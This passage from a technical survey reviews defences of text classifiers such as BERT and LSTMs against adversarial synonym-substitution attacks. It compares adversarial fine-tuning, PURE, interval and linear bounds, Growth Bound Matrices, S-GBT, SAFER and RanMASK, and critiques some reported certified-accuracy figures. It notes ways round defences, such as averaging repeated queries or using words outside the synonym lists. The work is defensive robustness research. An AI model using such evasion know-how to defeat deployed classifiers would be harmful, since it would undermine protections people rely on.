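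The three methods give similar accuracy when attacks are generated anew for each model. When Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against each trained BERT on AG News, accuracy was 31.6% with FreeLB, 31.0% with TA-VAT and 31.8% with InfoBERT, compared with 19.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. This gain can disappear when the limits on the attacker are looser. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.6% to 10.3% on SST-2 but lowered it from 9.9% to 8.6% on MR, another set of short film reviews.

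### FreeLB++ searches further

Li and colleagues suspected that the changes used in training were too small to prepare a classifier for real attacks. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News with different norm bounds and measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack:

| Norm bound | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
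| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Under TextFooler, removing the bound adds 15.3 points for FreeLB and 23.4 for PGD. PGD gets most of its gain by the time the bound reaches 0.1, while FreeLB gains more between 0.1 and 1. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB falls from 43.6% to 42.5%, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 texts.

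The last two rows are identical because the search is limited even without a bound. Each step moves δ by exactly α, so its length can grow by at most α:

‖δ_(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖δ_t‖ + α.

If δ starts at zero, its length is therefore at most tα after t steps. With a step size of 0.03, ten steps can reach a length of 0.3 and thirty steps a length of 0.9, so a bound of 1 would never take effect. A bound of 0.01 would cut δ to a third of its length after the first step. The length reaches 0.9 only if all thirty steps point the same way. If each step were perpendicular to the change so far, thirty steps would reach a length of only 0.16. With a random start, the limit is tα plus the length of the starting δ.

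Without the bound, the number of steps controls how far the search can go. Li and colleagues call this version FreeLB++. Its clean accuracy on AG News peaked at five steps and its accuracy under attack at about thirty. PGD without a bound reached its highest accuracy under attack at ten steps. FreeLB++ may tolerate a longer search because it also trains on the milder changes along the way, whereas PGD trains only on the final change.

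Li and colleagues suggest that a short search may explore too little of the space around a text to prepare the classifier for a strong attack. They also suggest that a very long search may produce inputs that no longer resemble the original, and that training on too many of these may harm the classifier. A simpler version of this explanation would be that a large enough change makes the original label wrong, just as a bad synonym can.

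With thirty steps on AG News, FreeLB++ had 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler and 95.1% on clean text. With ten steps on IMDB, it had 45.3% accuracy under TextFooler and 39.9% under BERT-Attack, while FreeLB had 29.4% and 21.7%. The lack of improvement under BERT-Attack therefore seems specific to AG News. FreeLB++ ranked first among the defences in that benchmark under most attacks, but Hou and colleagues later found that it lost much of its robustness under TextGrad.

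The FreeLB++ paper at one point mistakenly gives 30 and 10 as the step size, when they are the numbers of steps.

### Was the original bound really too small?

Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical bound and cite the FreeLB paper. But Zhu and colleagues, who wrote that paper, used 0.01 for only one of the nine GLUE tasks and bounds from 0.15 to 0.6 for the others. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses this range for its FreeLB baseline.

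With FreeLB's original settings, the small number of steps often limited the change to the word vectors more than the bound did. On SST-2, Zhu and colleagues set a bound of 0.6 but took only two steps of 0.1. The random start has a length of about 0.35, so the change could never be longer than about 0.55, and the bound had no effect. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) likewise attributes the small changes in FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT to their default of about three steps. A developer who wants more robustness from FreeLB should therefore both increase the number of steps and loosen the bound.

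### The cost of each update

FreeLB runs one forward and backward pass per step, so an update with thirty steps takes thirty passes, where ordinary fine-tuning takes one. Total training time rises by less, because some of the work in each update happens only once. In a test on BERT with five steps, FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, PGD 3.3 times and InfoBERT, in its version with adversarial training, 3.8 times. If FreeLB's time kept rising at the same rate, thirty steps would take about 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

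All of this extra computation happens during training. The finished classifier processes each text once, at normal speed, whereas DNE took three times as long as an ordinary BERT to classify texts in the same test.

### Why directions without words might matter

An attacker can only replace one word with another, so it isn't obvious why a classifier should benefit from training on vectors that match no word. The best argument for it concerns the slope of the loss. For a small move from vector v to vector v′, the loss changes by approximately

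(v′ − v) · g ≤ ‖v′ − v‖ × ‖g‖.

The left-hand side is the estimate that the fast gradient projection method uses to choose swaps. The right-hand side depends on the swap's length and the steepness of the loss, but not on the swap's direction. Training against the worst direction makes the loss less steep, which lowers this limit for every substitute, including words that aren't on any synonym list.

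In the earlier example of the fast gradient projection method, the swaps to the two synonyms had estimated effects of 0.2 and 0.6. The swaps have lengths of 0.57 and 0.54 and the gradient has a length of 1.12, so the limits on their estimated effects are 0.63 and 0.60. The second swap is almost exactly in the worst direction, while the first has an estimated effect well below its limit. Halving the gradient's length would halve both limits.

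This reasoning holds only while the loss is roughly linear. Training with a tiny bound may flatten the loss near the original vector but leave it steep further out, where the substitutes are. That would explain why a longer search helps.

One argument against this method is that its search may cover too small a distance. If an attacker makes n swaps of length d, the total change has length d√n. Changing 30% of the words in an average AG News item takes about 13 swaps, so even swaps of length 0.5 produce a total change of length 1.8. A search limited to length 1 includes such a text only if the typical swap is shorter than 0.28.

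An adversary that changes word vectors can make changes that no word swap could produce, but a norm bound also rules out many changes that a text attacker can make. Neither is therefore strictly stronger, although Zhu and colleagues call the first "strictly stronger" because of the extra changes it can make. TextFooler also measures closeness differently from adversarial fine-tuning. It looks for neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, whereas adversarial fine-tuning searches around the classifier's own vectors, where a good synonym may be far away and an antonym close by.

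*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) raises a more general version of the objection, describing penalties on a model's gradient, which work on images, as less effective on text because text is discrete. The ball's weak results in Dong and colleagues' experiments on small networks are consistent with this.

The FreeLB++ results show that training on vectors that don't correspond to words can improve accuracy under real attacks, so the strongest form of the objection is wrong. They don't establish that the flatter loss is the reason, because the ablation varies how far the search goes but not its direction. A better test would compare a search free to move in any direction with one of equal length that moves only towards real words.

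### Defences that skip the search

Because the search adds computation, some researchers have looked for training methods that don't need an attack. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) adapted Flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set level so that the classifier doesn't become overconfident. Their method, Flooding-X, takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but it has done poorly in later tests. On SST-2, its accuracy under TextFooler was 4.1%, compared with 6.3% for an undefended BERT. Bouri and Saoud, and later *S-GBT*, instead limit how much the classifier's output can change, which also lets them certify robustness.

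Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, change the network instead of the training data. Their method, PURE, takes the vectors that BERT's final layer produces for the words of a text and removes the direction in which they are collectively largest, known as the top principal component. If X now stands for these vectors, one per row, and v₁ for that direction, PURE computes

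X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ.

Suppose three words have the vectors (3, 1), (4, 0) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0). Removing it takes out the large part that the words have in common and leaves only their differences, which are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1).

PURE then uses a form of attention with no trainable parameters to combine each word's vector with the others, and averages the results into one vector for the text. The rest is ordinary fine-tuning. The vectors of very common words tend to align with the dominant direction, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that attackers take advantage of this pattern. Removing that direction should spread the vectors more evenly and leave attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit.

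The BERT experiments used complete test sets. The table shows six of the eight datasets. SUBJ is for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, CR contains product reviews, MRPC is for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and SICK tests entailment.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PURE | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, PGD | TextFooler, FreeLB | TextFooler, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
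| SST-2 | 92.1% | 90.9% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| SUBJ | 97.4% | 96.8% | 25.3% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 67.9% |
| CR | 92.3% | 88.8% | 4.0% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 37.2% |
| MR | 85.6% | 85.6% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| MRPC | 84.4% | 82.2% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| SICK | 86.9% | 84.3% | 20.8% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 38.7% |

PURE beats PGD and FreeLB on every dataset in the table, though only narrowly on SICK. On the other two datasets, which test common sense, PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.7% to 11.6% and from 3.3% to 7.6%. However, the comparison leaves out FreeLB++, so it doesn't show whether PURE beats adversarial fine-tuning with a longer search. PURE multiplies training time by only 1.2 and prediction time by 1.1.

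Removing the principal component contributes less than the paper's subtitle suggests, since the subtitle names only that step. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with the removal alone, 16.1% with the attention step alone and 30.4% with both.

Much of the gain also depends on randomness. PURE finds the dominant direction with a fast approximate method that uses random numbers. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where an undefended BERT scored 2.3%. The size of the effect on MRPC is uncertain, because in the paper's timing comparison the exact version has a much larger gain in robustness than these accuracies imply.

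Wang, Xiao and colleagues speculate that the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to construct a text that fools the classifier. If so, part of the apparent robustness may come from random variation in the confidence scores, which can cause TextFooler to miss a damaging swap. An attacker might do better by submitting each text several times and averaging the scores.

PURE also helps less on newer kinds of model. On Qwen2.5, a model trained to generate text, removing one component raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%. Removing five raised accuracy under attack by only another half a point and cut clean accuracy to 87.6%. All the models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters.

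## Proving robustness by bounding the model's output

Training on blends, attacked texts or shifted word vectors makes attacks fail more often, but it can't rule out that some untried combination of swaps still works. Interval bound propagation can prove that no such combination exists for some texts. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* both applied it to text classifiers in 2019. The method encloses the vectors of each word's synonym set in a box, then computes lower and upper limits on every value in the network for inputs inside those boxes. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case within these limits, no allowed combination of swaps can change the answer.

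### Carrying limits through a layer

A linear layer computes weighted sums such as a₁x₁ + ... + aₙxₙ + b. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the sum is largest when positive weights meet upper limits and negative weights meet lower ones:

upper limit = b + (sum of aᵢuᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of aᵢlᵢ over negative weights).

Swapping u and l gives the lower limit. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

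Take a word with the vector (1, 0), synonyms at (0.6, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.5), and a layer with weights (1, −2) and b = 0. The three words give outputs of 1, −0.2 and 0.2, so the true range is −0.2 to 1. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.5 in the second. Its limits are therefore

0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 2 × 0 = 1.2.

These limits come from the corners (0.6, 0.5) and (1.2, 0), which don't match any word. After a ReLU, the true range is 0 to 1, but the limits are 0 and 1.2.

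When the limits are loose, the method can fail to certify a robust text. If b were 0.3 and any output above zero meant "positive", the three words would give 1.3, 0.1 and 0.5, so no swap could change the answer. But the limits would be −0.1 and 1.5, so the method couldn't certify the text. It never certifies a text that an allowed swap can break.

Boxes also let every word in the text change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* uses a smaller region when the attacker may make at most k swaps. It takes every variant with a single swap, moves each one to k times its distance from the original text, and forms the convex hull of these points and the original. With k = 2, a text with two swaps lies halfway between two of the moved points, so the hull includes it. The program runs each corner of the hull through the first layer and uses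 ordinary interval limits after that. In the example above, this would give the exact range of −0.2 to 1 after the linear layer.

### Why the limits loosen with depth

The interval rules treat the inputs of each layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes p = x + y and q = x − y, and the next computes p + q and p − q. These equal 2x and 2y, so they lie between −2 and 2. The interval rule uses only the fact that p and q each lie between −2 and 2, so it gives limits of −4 and 4, which are twice as wide as the true range. Each further pair of such layers doubles that factor, so after twelve layers the limits are 64 times as wide as the true range.

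Training can counteract this. A linear layer turns input ranges of width uᵢ − lᵢ into an output range of width

|a₁|(u₁ − l₁) + ... + |aₙ|(uₙ − lₙ),

so the limits stay tight if the network gives little weight to coordinates in which synonyms differ. Both 2019 papers therefore add the worst-case loss, computed from the limits, to the ordinary training loss. The network learns to be robust and also to be easy to certify.

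*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* puts a trainable layer on top of fixed GloVe vectors and draws the boxes around the layer's outputs, so that training can fit synonyms into smaller boxes. Without this arrangement, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the IMDB development reviews. Training also started with shrunken boxes and gradually enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

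### Certified accuracy on reviews and sentence pairs

The next table gives the same paper's results on 1,000 IMDB reviews and the full SNLI test set. Each cell shows accuracy under the genetic attack (GA), followed by certified accuracy. True robustness lies between the two.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Random variants added | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
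| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

For the convolutional network trained on the bound, only 8 of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided. For the SNLI attention model trained with random variants, true robustness could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%, so interval bounds are almost useless on a model that wasn't trained on them.

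Training this way lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The convolutional network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Training took two to four times as long as usual. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running GA on them took over three hours.

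The 74.2% also depends on the paper's language-model filter, because the certificates cover only swaps that pass it. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used the same synonym table without this filter. Interval bounds then certified 68.6% of IMDB reviews, and accuracy under a hull-based attack was 74.8%.

### Checking the certificates against every variant

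True robustness can be measured directly when texts are short and few swaps are allowed. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, the researchers allowed up to three changes in each film-review sentence from SST. No sentence had more than 5,136 variants with synonym swaps, or about 1.4 million with typos, so they could run every variant through small convolutional networks. They also attacked the networks with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes.

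| Training | Synonyms, clean | Synonyms, HotFlip | Synonyms, all variants | Typos, clean | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random variants added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On HotFlip's examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

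A model trained on HotFlip's examples classifies 74.9% of sentences correctly under HotFlip's typo attack, but about two-thirds of those sentences have a variant that HotFlip missed and the model gets wrong. Compared with this model, training on the bound lowers clean accuracy by 4.8 points and raises true robustness by 47.3 points. With synonyms, it lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points and raises true robustness by only 1.9. Training on the bound is therefore most useful when the attacker has too many options for adversarial training to cover. For short sentences with few synonyms, the gain may not justify the lost accuracy.

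### Why BERT is out of reach for interval limits

Zhao and colleagues applied interval bound propagation to BERT but got no usable certificate, and their results table lists the score as not available. They explain that the bounds widen exponentially with depth, and even the smaller version of BERT has twelve layers.

Attention, which transformers such as BERT use to combine information from different words, makes the problem worse. It gives each word a weight through a softmax, so the weights sum to 1. Suppose a text has two words and each word's score can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. To find the upper limit on one word's weight, the interval rule combines that word's highest score with the other word's lowest, which gives 0.98. The second word has the same limit, so the two limits add up to 1.96, although the real weights always add up to 1.

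Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured the effect on small transformers they had trained from scratch with ordinary training. They calculated how far one word's vector could move in any direction before the proof failed, and compared this with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changed the answer. The table gives averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words.

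| Layers | Certified distance, interval limits | Certified distance, linear limits | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer shrinks the distance that interval bounds can certify by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by another factor of about 300. If each further layer also shrank it by a factor of 300, a twelve-layer model would have a certified distance of around 10⁻³¹. Training on the bounds tightens them in small networks, but for BERT it would have to start from bounds far too wide to be informative. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, note that loose interval bounds can also make training unstable.

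### Linear limits for transformers

The middle column of certified distances comes from linear relaxation. For each number in the network, this method keeps a lower and an upper bound, each written as a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. In the example with p and q, it would keep p as x + y and q as x − y, add them to get 2x, and find the correct range of −2 to 2.

Linear layers therefore add no error. Other operations do, because the method has to enclose each of them between straight lines or flat surfaces. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the line 0.75x + 0.75 is a valid upper limit. Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that can both vary. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y, Shi and colleagues use

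l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + lₓ y − lₓ u_y.

The errors still accumulate, but much more slowly. On Yelp, the certified distance is 48% of the distance to the nearest damaging word for a model with one layer, and 7% for a model with three. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

Xu and colleagues automated the calculation, so developers no longer have to derive the formulas by hand for each new network. They also adapted it to attacks that can make only a limited number of synonym swaps. A linear formula adds up a separate contribution from each word, so the worst six swaps are the six that individually lower the score most.

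They tested this on a transformer trained on SST-2. With ordinary training, the model had 82.0% clean accuracy. Linear limits certified 65.0% of sentences against one swap and 38.7% against six, while interval limits certified 0.6%. Training on interval limits raised certified accuracy against six swaps to 76.6%, with 78.4% clean accuracy. Training on a combination of interval and linear limits gave 77.4% certified and 78.5% clean accuracy. Linear limits are therefore far better for certifying an existing model, but adding them to interval limits during training raises certified accuracy by less than a percentage point.

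*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) studies encoder transformers, such as BERT, and searches for the largest distance ε within which the prediction provably stays the same. This guarantee covers a synonym only if its vector lies within ε of the original word's vector, and many good synonyms may be farther away.

### Growth Bound Matrices limit the slope

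Instead of following a box through the network, one can limit how steeply the output responds to the input. Bouri and Saoud proposed this for text classifiers in July 2025. Their Growth Bound Matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j, and the entry must be at least as large as the slope of that output in that coordinate, for every possible input:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ.

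If an attacker changes the input by δ, output i can then change by at most

Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + ... + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|.

For the layer with weights (1, −2), M is (1, 2). Moving from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4) can change the output by at most 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, and moving to (1.2, 0.5) can change it by at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2. The original output is 1, so the limits are −0.2 and 2.2. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is looser than the box's 1.2 because M measures how steep the output is, not whether it rises or falls.

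Training adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss. Adversarial fine-tuning also flattens the loss, but only around the points its search visits, whereas M applies everywhere. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB reviews, the penalty reduced the sum from 96.5 to 45.3. A pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

Bouri and Saoud derived M for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a state space model that processes a text in sequence without attention. The table gives accuracy on IMDB. PSO is a population-based attack that takes its candidate substitutes from the HowNet dictionary.

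| Model and defence | Clean | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional, Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| LSTM, interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| LSTM, Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The convolutional network gains almost no accuracy under the PWWS and GA attacks, but its clean accuracy is 8.5 points higher. S4 is much harder to protect. With the penalty, its accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

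### An attack result presented as a certificate

The paper's introduction claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points higher than with interval bounds. Both figures come from the PSO column above, where the LSTM scores 84.3% with the new method and 67.6% with interval bounds. They measure accuracy under one attack, not the share of texts for which robustness is proven. The paper defines only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for its experiments, so the method's certified accuracy is unknown.

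The published calculation doesn't prove that the LSTM is robust. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and passes a summary from each step to the next. Bouri and Saoud compute M only for the last step in each direction. Swapping a word in the middle of a review changes the summary that reaches this step, and the calculation doesn't limit the size of that change. A proof would have to bound the change through every step. If each step could amplify a change by 10%, 200 steps could amplify it about 190 million times.

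The paper also reports that BERT reaches 92.1% clean accuracy and 90.6% under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews, the latter twice the 45.3% it lists for FreeLB++. But BERT is frozen and only turns words into vectors, and the penalty applies to the smaller network on top. One swapped word can change BERT's vectors for the whole text, and M does not limit that change. The result is therefore evidence of robustness to TextFooler only, and it does not make it possible to certify BERT.

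### S-GBT adds a limit on curvature

The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, which Bouri, Saoud and a co-author introduced in *S-GBT* in June 2026, also limits how quickly the slope changes. Its entries T are upper limits on the second derivatives of the output, and training penalises both M and T. According to the paper, output i can change by at most

(sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all j) + ½ × (sum of Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ| over all j and k).

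For a given network, this guarantee is never tighter than the first sum alone, although the paper describes it as tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit because M covers the slope at every possible input, and the second sum is never negative. A limit on curvature would help if the first sum used the slope at the original text instead of M. For example, F(x) = x² has a slope of at most 2 and a second derivative of 2 for x between −1 and 1. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes F by 0.25. M alone gives a limit of 1, and the paper's formula gives 1.25. Using the actual slope at 0, which is zero, would give a limit of exactly 0.25. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from how the extra penalty changes what the network learns.

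The headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics. This is again accuracy under PSO, for a convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 63.3%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because only correctly classified texts count towards it. The reported figure can be higher because S-GBT's accuracy under attack covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

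The figures for Growth Bound Matrices in the same table are the same as those in the 2025 paper, which sampled its test texts at random. If those figures count all sampled texts, as the random sampling suggests, a fair comparison requires multiplying S-GBT's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, as the table does for PWWS.

| Dataset and model | Growth Bound Matrix, clean | Growth Bound Matrix, PWWS | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, PWWS as reported | S-GBT, PWWS as a share of all texts |
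|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.8% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 73.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

On this basis, S-GBT does worse than the older method in all four cases, though the difference for the LSTM on IMDB is small enough that it could be due to chance. S-GBT also does worse under GA and PSO after the same conversion. On these results, a developer who needs to classify as many attacked texts correctly as possible has no reason to prefer S-GBT.

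S-GBT also covers fewer architectures. The researchers derived it for LSTMs, again using only the last step in each direction, and for convolutional networks with a smooth activation function. The slope of a ReLU is constant except for a jump at zero, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the penalty has nothing to reduce. The same problem rules out models with linear dynamics, such as the S4 layer. Neither method covers transformers, because neither paper derives a bound for attention.

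## Proving robustness by random substitution and voting

Randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition, needs only a model's outputs, so it can certify deep models that interval bounds can't, such as BERT. It classifies many random variants of a text and returns the label with the most votes. A few altered words can affect only a limited share of the variants, so if the majority is large enough, no allowed attack can overturn it. The proof applies to this voting system, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base model.

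### How SAFER limits the effect of a swap

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates the variants by randomly substituting words. Each word has a synonym set, which contains the words the attacker may use, and a perturbation set, from which SAFER draws replacements with equal probability.

Suppose the attacker changes "clever" to "crafty", and the two words have perturbation sets of 100 members each, with 90 members in both. The overlap is then 0.9. If the attacker changes three words, each with an overlap of 0.9, the original and altered texts share 0.9³ = 72.9% of their variants. The base model classifies a shared variant the same way whichever text it came from, so only the other 27.1% of the votes can change.

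In general, if g(X, c) is the share of all variants of text X that the base model labels c, and X′ is the text after up to R swaps, then

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q, where q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × ... × o_R.

The o's are the R smallest overlaps in the text, each calculated for the worst replacement the attacker could choose. The theorem requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of the same size.

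In the worst case, the right label y loses a share q of the votes and the runner-up gains it. SAFER therefore certifies a text if

g(X, y) − g(X, runner-up) > 2q.

With two classes, the vote shares add up to 1, so the right label needs more than 0.5 + q of the votes, which is 77.1% in the example.

Ye and colleagues also prove that vote shares alone can't give a better limit. For any result of the vote, there is a possible base model whose correct answers fall on exactly the variants that the attack removes. A real model is unlikely to fail in this pattern, so the smoothed classifier may withstand attacks that its certificate doesn't cover.

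### From all variants to 5,000

A 200-word review with 100 possible replacements per word has 10^400 variants, so SAFER estimates the vote shares from a random sample of 5,000. To allow for sampling error, it subtracts a margin from the right label's lead:

margin = 2 × √((log(1/δ) + log C) / 2n),

where n is the number of variants, C the number of classes and δ the accepted risk of error. With 5,000 variants, two classes and a risk of 1%, the margin is 0.046. This raises the vote share needed in the example from 77.1% to 79.4%.

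A confidence of 99% means that the procedure has at most a 1% chance of certifying a text that doesn't meet the condition. The certificate refers to the exact vote shares, but the classifier has to estimate these from a limited sample for each attacked text. If the attack leaves only a narrow majority, the sample can produce the wrong label by chance.

### Why whole reviews can get a certificate

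SAFER lets the attacker change every word. If every word in a 200-word review had an overlap of 0.9, the original and altered texts would share fewer than one variant in a billion, and even a unanimous vote could not certify the prediction. Certification is possible only if the product of the overlaps exceeds 0.5, which for 200 words requires an average overlap above 0.996.

SAFER reaches such values by grouping words. It links each word to its synonyms, their synonyms and so on. If a group has fewer than 100 words, each member's perturbation set is the whole group, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swaps within the group don't affect the vote. In larger groups, each word's perturbation set contains only the 100 members most similar to it, so the overlap can be lower.

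The maximum size of the perturbation set therefore controls a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured with a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum size of the perturbation set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer is certified, but the random variants differ so much from the original that the model often misclassifies them.

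On the same synonym sets, training with interval bounds certified 79.74% of the reviews, so SAFER's lead with this network could be due to chance in a test of 1,250 reviews. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with BERT, where it certified 87.35%. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, it certified 24.92%, a clear improvement over the 14.00% for interval bounds, though three-quarters of the reviews still have no certificate.

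The result for BERT depends heavily on the synonym sets. When Zhao and colleagues tested SAFER with the table from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, in which chains of neighbours connect "good" to "terrible", it certified only 69.20% of IMDB reviews. They also found that SAFER greatly reduced clean accuracy, from 96% to 82% in one comparison, because its random variants mixed unrelated words.

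### A single word outside the list voids the proof

SAFER's theorem covers only replacements from the assumed synonym sets. If an attacker substitutes even one word from outside those sets, such as an unlisted synonym or a misspelling, its perturbation set may share no words with the original word's. The overlap is then zero, q is 1, and the limit allows every vote to change, so the certificate no longer holds.

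Ye and colleagues note that TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 20.1% accuracy, while their model's accuracy under attack is guaranteed to be at least 87.35%. This guarantee holds only if TextFooler is restricted to their synonym sets, and the standard version also tries other words. They leave attacks with unlisted words to future work, and suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every synonym set as a simple first step.

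### RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do not need a list. Their method, RanMASK, makes each variant by hiding a fixed share of the words at random, using the marker that hides words in BERT's pretraining. They also train the base model on texts with hidden words.

If a variant hides all the words that the attacker changed, it is identical to the corresponding variant of the original text. For a text of h words of which k stay visible, the chance that at least one of d changed words is visible is

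Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. With 100 words and 90% of them hidden, ten stay visible. The chance that all d changed words are hidden is then

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × ..., with d factors.

For six changed words this is 0.522, so at most 47.8% of the votes can change, and a unanimous vote still gives the right label. For seven it is 0.467, so more than half the votes could change, and even a unanimous vote could be overturned. The guarantee for a 100-word text therefore covers at most six changed words, or five if the right label has 95% of the votes and four if it has 90%.

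RanMASK protects against an attacker who may replace only a few words, but with anything, including synonyms, misspellings and unrelated words. SAFER's attacker may change every word, but only to listed synonyms. In a typical benchmark, TextFooler may change about 13 words of an average AG News item, far more than RanMASK can cover.

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa, using 1,000 variants to choose the label and another 5,000 to certify it with 95% confidence. The table shows how many changes they certified for at least half of the test texts.

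| Share of words hidden | AG News, clean | AG News, changes certified | SST-2, clean | SST-2, changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
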